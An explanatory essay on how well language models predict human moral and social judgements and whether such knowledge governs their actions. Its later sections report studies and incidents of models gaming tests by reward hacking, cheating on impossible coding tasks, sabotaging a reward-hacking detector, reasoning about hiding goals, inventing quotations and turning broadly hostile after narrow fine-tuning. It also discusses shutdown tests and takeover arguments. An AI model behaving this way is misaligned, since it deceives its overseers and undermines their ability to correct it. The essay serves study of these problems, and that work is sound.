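Researchers can test whether a model knows human values by describing a situation, asking the model how people would judge it, and comparing its answer with what people said. They don't have to find those values inside the network. This test measures whether the model can predict people's judgements, not whether it acts on them.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, an early large test with more than 130,000 examples. Most describe everyday situations that differ in some morally important detail. For example, it is usually fine to take a penny lying in the street, but not cash from a wallet lying there. The best model was trained on labelled examples and scored 71% on average and 48% on a harder selection, where guessing would have scored 24%. GPT-3, a much larger model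 that saw only a few examples in its prompt, scored 39% and 32%. A model trained to rank situations by how pleasant they are made some absurd mistakes, rating the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident, and winning \$100,000 as more pleasant than winning \$101,101.

A year later, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. Its predictions often matched what people expected. By 2025, researchers could ask a general-purpose model how people would rate something, without this special training.

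### Predicting the average American

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or playing cards in church, made by pairing 37 behaviours with 15 situations. In a survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), giving about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating, repeated the request five times and averaged the answers. They compared how far the model's estimates typically were from the survey averages with how far each participant's ratings were.

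| Model | Average error, in points | Participants beaten | Participants beaten with whole-number answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

It may seem odd that a model could know people's opinions better than people do. But the participants weren't predicting the average. They gave their own ratings, which can be written as

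$$r_{is}=\mu_s+d_{is},$$

where $\mu_s$ is the average for scenario $s$ and $d_{is}$ is how far person $i$ departs from it. Someone who knows $\mu_s$ exactly, but happens to like singing on buses, will still be a long way from the average when rating it.

The survey's figures suggest that a typical person's rating is about 1.6 points from the average, more than twice as far as GPT-4.5's. The median standard error of a scenario's average was 0.32, which with 40 ratings implies a standard deviation of about $0.32\times\sqrt{40}\approx 2$ points between people. The 1.6-point estimate assumes the ratings are roughly bell-shaped. The survey average is itself an estimate, so even someone who knew the true national average would miss the survey average by about a quarter of a point.

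Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but argue that someone who rates a behaviour's appropriateness is mostly reporting a shared norm, so each rating is also an estimate of the average. This argument is only partly convincing, because people often know that their own view is unusual. A fairer comparison would ask people to predict the average too. The models' accuracy is impressive even without the comparison. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings, and GPT-5's for 91%.

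A good score here means staying close to the average, as the mathematician Olle Häggström explains in a blog post, *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025). Somebody with unusual but carefully considered views would score badly.

### Mistakes the models share

The models tended to make mistakes in the same direction. All four overestimated how acceptable Americans find kissing at the movies, which participants rated 4.57 on average and the models rated between 6.11 and 7.53. They also underestimated how acceptable Americans find mumbling at the movies, which participants rated 4.00 and the models rated below 2. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and novels may make kissing in cinemas seem more welcome than it is, and that the models may not have accounted for mumbling being the politest way to talk during a film.

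Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. The researchers compared every model with the same survey averages, so sampling error in those averages would produce a correlation of roughly 0.1 even between unrelated models, based on the figures above. The rest probably comes from similar training data or similar ways of interpreting the scenarios. Averaging several models' answers would therefore remove less error than if their errors were independent, and a developer who uses one model to check another's judgement would miss some mistakes that both models make.

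Some shared mistakes disappear in newer models. GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all underestimated how acceptable it is to read in church, probably because they interpreted "reading" as reading a novel, while the participants thought of hymns and prayers. GPT-5 overestimated it instead.

### Do correct answers show understanding?

Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) argue in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* that a model can give acceptable answers in common situations without understanding the values involved. They call this weak alignment. Strong alignment requires a system to understand people's intentions and reason about what their actions will cause, and they think a model needs these abilities to recognise situations that put human values at risk. As evidence, they examined word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside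 a model, and found that the nearest neighbours of some value words differed from the words people would associate with them.

However, word embeddings are weak evidence about a whole model. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a simple system that averaged the embeddings of the words in each scenario. It scored 34% on ETHICS, while BERT-large, a network that uses word order, scored 56%. Yet the embeddings were trained on 840 billion tokens of text, and BERT was pretrained on only about 3 billion. Much of the information a model extracts about a situation therefore depends on how it combines the words.

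It is also hard to do well on the 555 scenarios with stock answers, because the researchers paired every behaviour with every situation, including doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator. Few people can have written about that, so a model has to combine what it knows about jigsaws with what it knows about elevators. The survey extends a method from 1974, so models may have read similar ratings, but some of their answers are too far off for copying to explain. Reading in church supports Khamassi and colleagues' argument better, because three models seem to have relied on the usual meaning of "reading" where the setting changed it.

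A more recent study supports part of their objection. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared people and models on both their ethical judgements and the reasons they selected for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority judgement in 88% to 89% of cases. To compare reasons, the researchers used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of reasons two sets share by the number of different reasons in the two sets together:

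$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If one person cites honesty and harm while another cites harm and loyalty, the index is one third, because they share one of the three principles cited. For commonsense principles, the average was 0.350 between people and models, 0.420 among people, and 0.687 among the frontier models. People who agree about a case often disagree about why, and a model's reasons overlap with a person's only slightly less than another person's do. The models' reasons overlap with one another much more than people's do, which fits the pattern of shared mistakes.

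So current models can predict a large share of ordinary judgements, whether or not this counts as understanding. If models and people reach the same judgements for different reasons, the difference should matter most in cases unlike those tested.

Models may also describe people as better than they are. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), which tested models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, reports this bias. Post-training may contribute by rewarding pleasant answers. A model with this bias could know that people disapprove of spite and still underestimate how common it is.

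### Whose values do the models know?

In 2022, Rebecca Johnson and colleagues gave GPT-3 texts that expressed values from several countries, and found that its output sometimes shifted those values towards ones more common in the United States. Two years later, Yan Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on a map of cultural values based on international surveys, and found them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

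Recent models still show this slant. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave personal dilemmas from ten countries to three frontier models, including GPT-5.4, and scored 840 answers against national survey data. On average, the advice was more individualist than people in those countries are, and the gap was largest in Nigeria. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey data, apparently because the models relied on a traditional stereotype of Japanese society.

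A model that gives individualist advice might still know perfectly well that Nigerians would disagree. To find out, somebody has to ask it what Nigerians think. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, did this for 90 societies, including Nigeria's neighbours in Africa, using ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average rating. A simple way to write that average for scenario $s$ in society $c$ is

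$$m_{sc}=\alpha_s+\beta_c+\gamma_{sc}.$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is how acceptable people generally find the scenario, $\beta_c$ is how permissive the society is, and $\gamma_{sc}$ is whatever is particular to that society's view of that scenario.

The models estimated $\alpha_s$ well. Within a society, the correlation between their estimates and the real ratings across scenarios averaged between 0.83 and 0.87. They estimated the other two terms much less accurately. For a given scenario, the correlation across societies averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, and the models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. The models can predict which behaviour people everywhere find more acceptable, but often can't predict which societies object more to a given behaviour.

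The models did best on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in behaviour they find vulgar. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking. Prompts in local languages helped a little, but none of the models reproduced the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even in Arabic. On average, all four models also erred on the side of caution, predicting that people would be stricter than they were.

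When the researchers didn't name a society, three models' answers were closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But the models' answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, so the default is a model's idea of an American, which may differ from real Americans.

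About 70% of the survey's respondents in a typical society were students, and the samples did not represent whole countries. To check whether this explained the poor results, the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, but its accuracy across societies barely improved.

### How reliable are the measurements?

Some researchers doubt that cultural slant is stable enough to measure in this way. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) argues that small changes in a prompt can alter a model's apparent cultural values, so the result may come from the test more than from the model. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on the problem. They gave twelve models ten questions from international values surveys and calculated, for each model $m$ and question $q$,

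$$\text{NSR}(m,q)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}.$$

The numerator adds the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt to the variation between 30 differently worded prompts. The denominator is the spread between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, which means that in those cases the noise was larger than the differences between models. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, about the distance between some countries.

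All ten models that answered enough questions still landed in the half of the map that Western countries tend to occupy. So the noise makes it hard to tell which of two models is more Western, but it doesn't remove the general slant. The ratio may also exaggerate the problem because it adds two standard deviations. If the two sources of noise are independent, 0.6 and 0.6 combine to about 0.85, not 1.2. Nine of the twelve models were small enough to run on a personal computer, although GPT-4o also exceeded the limit on six of ten questions.

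Better prompts can reduce some of this instability. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* that simple prompting strategies made models' judgements less sensitive to wording and helped models better reproduce the full range of people's answers. One of their datasets contained 144 moral scenarios rated by a sample representative of the United States, so those ratings provide little evidence of how well models know the values of other societies.

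Cultural differences are also smaller for clear-cut cases. Hendrycks and colleagues gave part of ETHICS to annotators in India, who agreed with 93.9% of the labels from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The researchers had excluded divisive topics, so the figure is weak evidence of how much people agree in general. But it does suggest that people widely share the most basic prohibitions, which matter most to the worry about a destructive machine.

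### What if ordinary values are wrong about cows?

Any test that treats the average human rating as the correct answer can reward a model for predicting a view that nobody holds. For example, most people accept killing cows for food, but many do not, and some regard it as a serious wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of people rate its acceptability 9 out of 10 and the other 20% rate it 0. The average is 7.2, which nobody chose. A model that predicts 7.2 gets a perfect score, while the 0 given by people who think slaughter is wrong counts as a large error.

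LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is. They would prefer researchers to talk about values instead of ethics, and to say whose values they mean. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a high score on these tests as a sign of good morals. The tests can still measure whether a model knows what a particular group of people thinks, which is a factual matter.

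*Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested models on 1,003 statements that discriminate against animals because of their species. The statements cover 44 species, with fish, pigs and rabbits among the most common. Each model classified each statement as speciesist or not and, separately, as morally wrong or acceptable. The models usually recognised the statements as speciesist but rarely classified them as morally wrong.

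A model gets full marks on the second task only if it condemns every statement. But the researchers chose statements that reflect attitudes common in the English-speaking West, so a model that knows ordinary values should expect many people to accept them. A low score may therefore mean that the model understands ordinary opinion accurately. The benchmark can't show whether a low score is also a moral failing, because that depends on whether ordinary opinion about animals is mistaken.

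People have often changed their minds about what is acceptable, which gives some reason to suspect that today's ordinary values may be mistaken too. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) found that even everyday manners change. Current models are poor at tracking such changes. In the 2026 study of 90 societies, the researchers also asked the four models to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, and compared the results with two surveys. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65% of scenarios. The other three scored between 46% and 52%, below the 56% they would have scored by always guessing that people had become more permissive. A system that treated its present estimate of ordinary values as final could preserve mistakes that people would otherwise have corrected.

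Still, the hamburger machine's plan is much worse than anything the two sides disagree about. A vegetarian and a cattle farmer disagree about slaughterhouses, but both would object to the plan, and a model can predict this without knowing who is right about meat. Ordinary values would therefore protect people quite well and keep cows from disappearing. They would protect an individual cow much less, because a machine that followed them perfectly could still kill cattle for hamburgers.

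## Does a model that knows human values act on them?

A machine could correctly predict that everybody would be horrified by its plan for the cows and still carry it out. MIRI's researchers had made this point for years before language models could hold a conversation. Then GPT-4 answered moral questions sensibly and mostly followed instructions as people intended, and a dispute began over how much of the problem remained.

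### Did GPT-4 solve part of the problem?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies progress in AI, argued in 2023 that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving value specification, a problem MIRI used to call hard. He accepted that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and that a machine can understand values without caring about them. But knowledge hidden inside a machine is no use as a specification, because the machine might lie about it or say nothing, whereas GPT-4 gave its judgements openly to anyone who asked. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to describe any outcome to such a model and have it judge the outcome, so the model would serve as the function that the Outcome Pump's user could not write down.

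Barnett thought MIRI had only required the function to be about as good as an ordinary person's judgement, though someone could object that a powerful optimiser needs a much better one. Yudkowsky's essay on wishes was about the judgements the wisher would make, and he later wrote that current techniques could not even produce an AI that refrained from disassembling everyone. Barnett also cited Soares, who had written in 2016 that it would not be easy to extract preferences safely from a model of a human.

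Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought prediction was the hard part, and that complexity caused trouble at a later step, when trying to get something into an AI's preferences. He considers this process unreliable whatever the content, and harder and more dangerous for something with many parts than for a single bit of information.

One participant summed up Barnett's answer as a short piece of code that calls GPT and asks it what's good. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that you could just as briefly write an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up what's good, and that nobody thinks telephones solve alignment. He wanted to see a specific way to use GPT-4 that would solve a part of the problem that phoning a friend, or even a moral philosopher, would not.

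In the analogy, the person on the phone knows little about the machine's plans, thinks much more slowly than the machine and can't take in everything it has considered. But when a language model works as an agent, the network that writes a plan could also judge it, using the same information. Another participant compared this to consulting someone as clever as you whose mind is plugged directly into yours. This is a good answer to the objection that asking would be slow or uninformed, but it doesn't show that the network will use its judgement when it chooses what to do. A model can write a plan without considering whether people would accept it, or consider this and go ahead anyway.

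Soares thought that ethical dilemmas were the wrong test. A model may know that you should call an ambulance if a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but he thought the hard part was finding something that stays good when a very powerful system optimises for it. Barnett asked him what specifically future models would be unable to do. Soares suggested training a model only on writing from before 1990 and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to propose anything like the indirect schemes that alignment researchers later devised, such as aiming for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He admitted that this only tangentially tests the ability he had in mind.

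Soares also said that pointing a machine at human judgement indirectly was probably the right general answer to the specification problem, although the details could go wrong. He thought most of the difficulty was in getting an AI to pursue any chosen aim. So he and Barnett disagreed less about specification than the length of their argument suggests. A MIRI researcher also conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language so well before it could match people at science. This matters because researchers can use a model that understands ordinary language while it is still too weak to be dangerous. I think Barnett was right about ordinary cases.

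### The genie that doesn't care

In 2013, Bensinger described the difference between knowing human values and caring about them. He imagined summoning a superintelligence, wishing for his values to be fulfilled and ending up in a heap of ashes. It couldn't have been too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, because then it wouldn't be a superintelligence. If it hated him, somebody must have built it to hate. The remaining possibility is that it knows what he meant but doesn't care.

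Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, had objected that a machine which confused making people happy with putting them all on a dopamine drip would be too confused to be dangerous. Bensinger replied that such a machine needn't be confused. He assumed programmers would write a fairly simple "seed" program, which would then improve itself. The mature machine could explain exactly what they had wanted, but it wouldn't exist yet when they wrote the seed's objective, so they couldn't ask it. They also couldn't just tell the seed to adopt human values once it was clever enough to understand them. Somebody would have to write that instruction in code too, and a mistake in the code would determine what the machine later tried to become.

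One of MIRI's research agendas compares a model that knows human values but doesn't act on them to people who use contraception. These people know that natural selection gave them sexual pleasure because it led to reproduction, but they don't feel that they have misunderstood something.

Language models weaken the argument's claim about timing. A current model understands the ordinary meaning of "be kind" long before it could take over anything, and its developers can use that understanding in the rest of its training, as Anthropic does when Claude helps produce training material from Claude's constitution. But using a concept to write training examples does not guarantee that the finished model will act on it.

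### Does reality correct bad aims?

Bensinger extended Soares's point about objectives by giving a reason to expect machines to learn facts more reliably than good aims. Reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs. A flaw in reasoning that leads it to misunderstand chemistry will probably also cause trouble in economics and astronomy, but indifference to human welfare doesn't make anyone worse at astronomy.

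A critic answered that what bites back in training is up to the developers. Suppose half of the training examples reward decent behaviour. The model then pays for misbehaving just as it pays for getting a fact wrong. Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell(x,\pi_\theta(x))\big].$$

Here $x$ is a situation from the training data $D$, $\pi_\theta(x)$ is what the model does in it, and the loss $\ell$ can penalise cruelty as easily as arithmetic errors.

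But this formula includes only what the model does, not why it does it. Bensinger gave the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi but makes diamonds for now because its developers want diamonds. Like Hubinger's schemers, it gets the same loss as a model with the intended aim, so training doesn't correct its aim.

Bensinger also argued that improving at one ability tends to help with others, as with Atari games, but acquiring half of human values creates no pressure to acquire the rest. The critic replied that a model that has learned never to lie, but not that it may lie to Nazis, will do badly when tested on that case, and that corrections address smaller mistakes as the larger ones disappear. This is true if somebody tests the case, but nobody would be left to correct an AI that had destroyed the world.

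Developers correct a great deal of bad conduct during training, so the claim that reality corrects beliefs but not aims is too strong for that stage. The claim is closer to the truth after deployment. If a deployed system is wrong about how much weight a bridge can carry, the error will show when the bridge is used. But if the system is wrong about whom the bridge is for, somebody has to notice and be able to change the system.

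### What would show that a model cares?

Sceptics often say that training hasn't made a model care about anything, only predict what comes next. One alignment researcher asked how they know this, and what they would expect to see if training had made the model care.

One reply was that a complete emulation of a human brain would certainly care about things, since it would reproduce whatever caring consists of in humans. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help us judge a language model. Another participant, who largely sided with MIRI, said that current models do care about people's preferences. For him the question was whether a powerful model would do so robustly, without also caring about the wrong things or breaking down when it pursued its goals harder. His answer is much better because it can be tested. He said he would change his mind to some extent if developers could make models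 that resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training, without separate input and output filters.

Asking a model how it would act is a weak test of how it will act. In one example from these arguments, a user tells GPT-4 that they need to shut it down to adjust its goals and asks whether that is all right, and GPT-4 agrees. A critic pointed out that the user has not tried to shut anything down, and that someone who wanted to would end the program without asking. He proposed instead that researchers pause an agent halfway through a task, insert an observation that the user is about to turn it off, and check whether its next plan allows the shutdown. He expected the agents of the time to pass, but thought this would tell us little about other kinds of system. Another researcher suggested measuring, over many situations, how well a model's account of what it would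 do predicts what it does.

What happens to the cows depends mainly on whether the model's judgement that a plan is unacceptable reliably stops it from carrying out the plan, and much less on whether we call any of this caring. Experiments can't settle that for every future system, but they have shown a good deal about how training connects a model's knowledge of good and bad to its behaviour.

### Bad code and broad misconduct

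In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code. In each example, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated getting rid of humanity. On eight selected questions, about one in five of its answers were of this kind, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

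The usual way to measure it is to have another AI model score each answer from 0 to 100, once for coherence and once for alignment. The rate is then

$$r=\frac{\text{answers with coherence above 50 and alignment below 30}}{\text{answers with coherence above 50}}.$$

The coherence condition is there to exclude answers that are merely broken.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used insecure code again, but this time the user asked for it for a class on computer security. The model did not become broadly bad. So the code alone doesn't explain the effect, and it seems to matter what providing the code implies about the assistant.

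A rough way to think about this is to treat fine-tuning as evidence about what sort of character the model is supposed to play. Let $H$ be a helpful character, $B$ a malicious one and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the training examples. Then

$$\frac{P(B\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(H\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(H)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i\mid B)}{P(x_i\mid H)}.$$

Suppose the malicious character starts at odds of one to a million against the helpful one, and each example is twice as likely to come from the malicious character. Twenty examples would make the odds about even. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so even 6,000 examples would barely change the odds. The odds and likelihoods here are invented, and the picture is too simple, since the real model still answered most questions acceptably. It also leaves out a third character, who writes bad code but is otherwise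 decent.

Why doesn't the model learn to be that third character? Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues looked into this with models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Ordinary fine-tuning made the models bad in general. To get one that was bad only about medicine, the researchers had to penalise it for changing its answers on other subjects:

$$L_{\text{narrow}}(\theta)=L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D(\theta,\theta_0),$$

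where $D$ measures how far the new model's answers on those subjects differ from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The narrow solution therefore exists. But the general one fits the medical data with a smaller change to the model and survives random disturbances better, and when the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the model moved towards it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach other solutions by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong runs in which a model fitted the narrow data about as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

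### Villains inside the model

OpenAI's researchers looked for the cause inside the network with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the feature that most effectively pushed the original model towards misalignment was one they named the "toxic persona". In the pretraining data, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks that try to make the assistant adopt a different persona. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains that a model picks up patterns of behaviour from text and can come to act like different types of people.

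To test whether a feature causes behaviour, researchers can *steer* the model. If $h$ is the internal activity at some point in the text and $v$ is the direction that corresponds to the feature, they replace $h$ with

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

and see what the model writes. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did this with four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. By steering single features they got up to 62% misaligned answers from models that had been well behaved, and they brought misaligned models back almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text that activates the same features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

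This is fairly good news for anyone who hopes that "good" is a simple target. A few thousand narrow examples can lead a model to a broad concept of bad conduct that it already formed in pretraining, so examples of good conduct may lead it to a broad concept of good conduct. This fits the argument that a short description of human values is enough for a model that already knows them.

It is also bad news, because giving harmful advice on subjects the training never touched takes some knowledge of what is harmful, and that knowledge evidently didn't prevent the behaviour. A model learns what people admire and how villains talk from the same novels, and it doesn't take much training to switch it from one to the other. These results won't surprise someone who thinks a model's good behaviour is a role it plays.

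"Good" and "bad" also don't seem to be opposite ends of a single scale, since losing its good character apparently isn't enough to make a model act badly. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that are less active in misaligned models. Turning several of these back up made misaligned models behave well again, but turning down many of the most effective ones in the original model did little to make it misbehave.

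Misaligned models also differ in how they misbehave. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different mixes of these behaviours. Earlier researchers had noticed that training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice produces models that recommend harmful things. If training simply switched on a single concept of badness, the models should misbehave in more similar ways. Even training on certain aesthetic preferences can cause misalignment, which is hard to explain if the model only generalises from wrongdoing.

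### How solid is the effect?

Eight questions give only a rough estimate of how often a model misbehaves. If a model always misbehaved on half of all possible questions and never on the rest, the standard error of its estimated rate would be about 18 percentage points with eight randomly chosen questions and 2.5 with 400. Other researchers have found that the rate also shifts when a different AI judge scores the same answers, or when the thresholds change. Some of the apparent misalignment may come from models that fine-tuning has simply made worse at everything.

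*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that most of a misaligned model's apparent recovery after only a handful of good examples depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly switch the models between good and bad behavior. They conclude that the effect is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied, and may partly reflect quirks of the data.

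I think the effect is real. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items, removed those on the subject of the fine-tuning, and compared most of the models with controls trained on the same prompts but with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. They ran each combination only once, though, so small differences between models may not mean much. The brittleness shouldn't reassure either side, because if answer length can determine how quickly a model recovers its good conduct, the link between what it knows and what it does is worryingly loose.

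### When cheating on tests spreads

The experimenters chose the bad examples in these experiments on purpose. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that something similar could happen in the kind of training that companies use. The misconduct began with reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training measure without doing what it was meant to capture. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes some tests can make the program exit early with a signal that the tests passed.

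The researchers took a pretrained model, gave it extra documents that described such tricks, and trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be exploitable. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point, its other behaviour got worse in ways nobody had trained. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about hiding its goals. When the researchers had it work on code for an AI safety project, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

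The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training based on conversations. Afterwards, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when acting as an agent in some tasks. Testing a model only through conversation can therefore miss misbehavior.

When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as often, in over 99% of cases, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. Researchers call this *inoculation prompting*. As with the request for insecure code for a class, the context changes what the behavior implies. Cheating with permission is not evidence of a bad character, so training on it is less likely to make the model act like one elsewhere.

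So a model's moral concepts shape what it learns from an act. Developers can use this, but they can only excuse misconduct they know about, as they did with cheating on tests. Excusing an act may also hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can leave a model that seems fine in standard tests but misbehaves when something in the context triggers it. A model that has learned to cheat only when a prompt permits it is an improvement, as long as it doesn't mistake anything else for permission.

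### Does alignment happen by default?

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the pessimistic answer in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems more than they design them, and that what a system ends up wanting will be related to its training only in odd and unpredictable ways. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for finding energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. If the same thing happens to an AI, its good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what it would do with many more options. Emergent misalignment partly fits this picture. Nobody predicted from the insecure code what the model would say about humanity, but the model behaved like a recognisably human villain, which is less odd than the argument suggests.

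Two months later the alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued almost the opposite. He thought that models learn good and bad in pretraining, and that a little further training pushes them towards the good. He described current systems as nice and somewhat naive, and pointed out that more and more reinforcement learning had mostly made them better at doing what developers wanted. In one experiment, a trading agent under pressure from colleagues bought shares on an inside tip, but it almost never did so when the prompt strongly discouraged such behaviour. In another, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and lies fell from 25% to 5%. Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December because, he told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, there was "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI under human control.

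Many readers were unconvinced. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document it couldn't read, and it invented some that said exactly what he had hoped to find. When he insisted on real ones, it invented more. Garriga-Alonso agreed that making up quotations is literally dishonest but compared it to fumbling rather than deliberate deception. Others suggested that "bullshitting" was a better word than "lying", since the model may not keep track of the truth at all. Either way, a model that knows people dislike invented quotations and supplies them anyway is an everyday example of a model not acting on what it knows.

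Another reader cited Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic gave the model programming tasks that were impossible to complete without cheating, and told it plainly to say so and not to write code just to pass the tests. It cheated on 35% of them. This is direct evidence against the idea that models behave well once they are told clearly what not to do. The tasks were deliberately unusual, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the model cheats in ordinary work.

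Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, agreed with much of the optimistic case. He considers current models quite well aligned, and assigns a probability below 50% to each specific failure he fears. His main worry is that a misaligned model could sabotage safety research and pass its own aims on to its successor. Garriga-Alonso hopes instead that each aligned model will help align the next, slightly cleverer one. Hubinger replied that the steps between models are getting larger, because capabilities grow exponentially. A researcher who had worked on measuring AI capabilities objected that whether growth looks exponential depends on the units. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, but a rating based on how often one model beats another has risen in roughly a straight line. Hubinger granted that the measurement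 is tricky. The argument depends on how hard it is for one model to supervise the next, and neither scale measures that directly.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is encouraged that researchers can improve their safeguards with each new model. But he told Transformer that they are still working "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman yet. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, partly because current models were better aligned than he had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, said that basic methods for supervising strong models with weaker ones had worked better than he had expected, but that a lot would start to fail once models were far more capable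 than people.

All of them said these things before the summer of 2026, when AI agents went well beyond their tasks in several incidents. Garriga-Alonso compares alignment to building bridges, where engineers learn from each collapse. He thinks developers can fail many times and still be all right, so a single incident wouldn't refute his case. His case would be much weaker if the same kind of failure kept returning after developers had understood it and tried to train it away.

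## Why would a goal-driven machine take the cows apart?

In the classical argument, a machine's objective determines what it does, even if the machine knows what humans value. The hamburger machine looks for the plan that yields the most hamburgers. It takes the cows apart because they are useful and because living cows don't count toward its objective. Neither fact would be enough alone. The rings of Saturn don't count toward the objective either, but the machine will leave them where they are until it has a use for ice. If living cows did count, the machine would have to weigh their usefulness against their loss.

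### A hundred units of land and matter

Suppose a country has 100 units of land and matter. The machine uses $x$ of them for hamburgers, which leaves $y=100-x$ for everything else people care about, including forests, houses, cows and the people themselves. Let the true value of the result be

$$V=\ln x+\ln y.$$

The logarithms mean that each extra unit of either quantity is worth less than the one before, and that running out of either would be a disaster. The machine, however, maximises only $x$.

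| Hamburgers ($x$) | Everything else ($y$) | True value ($V$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

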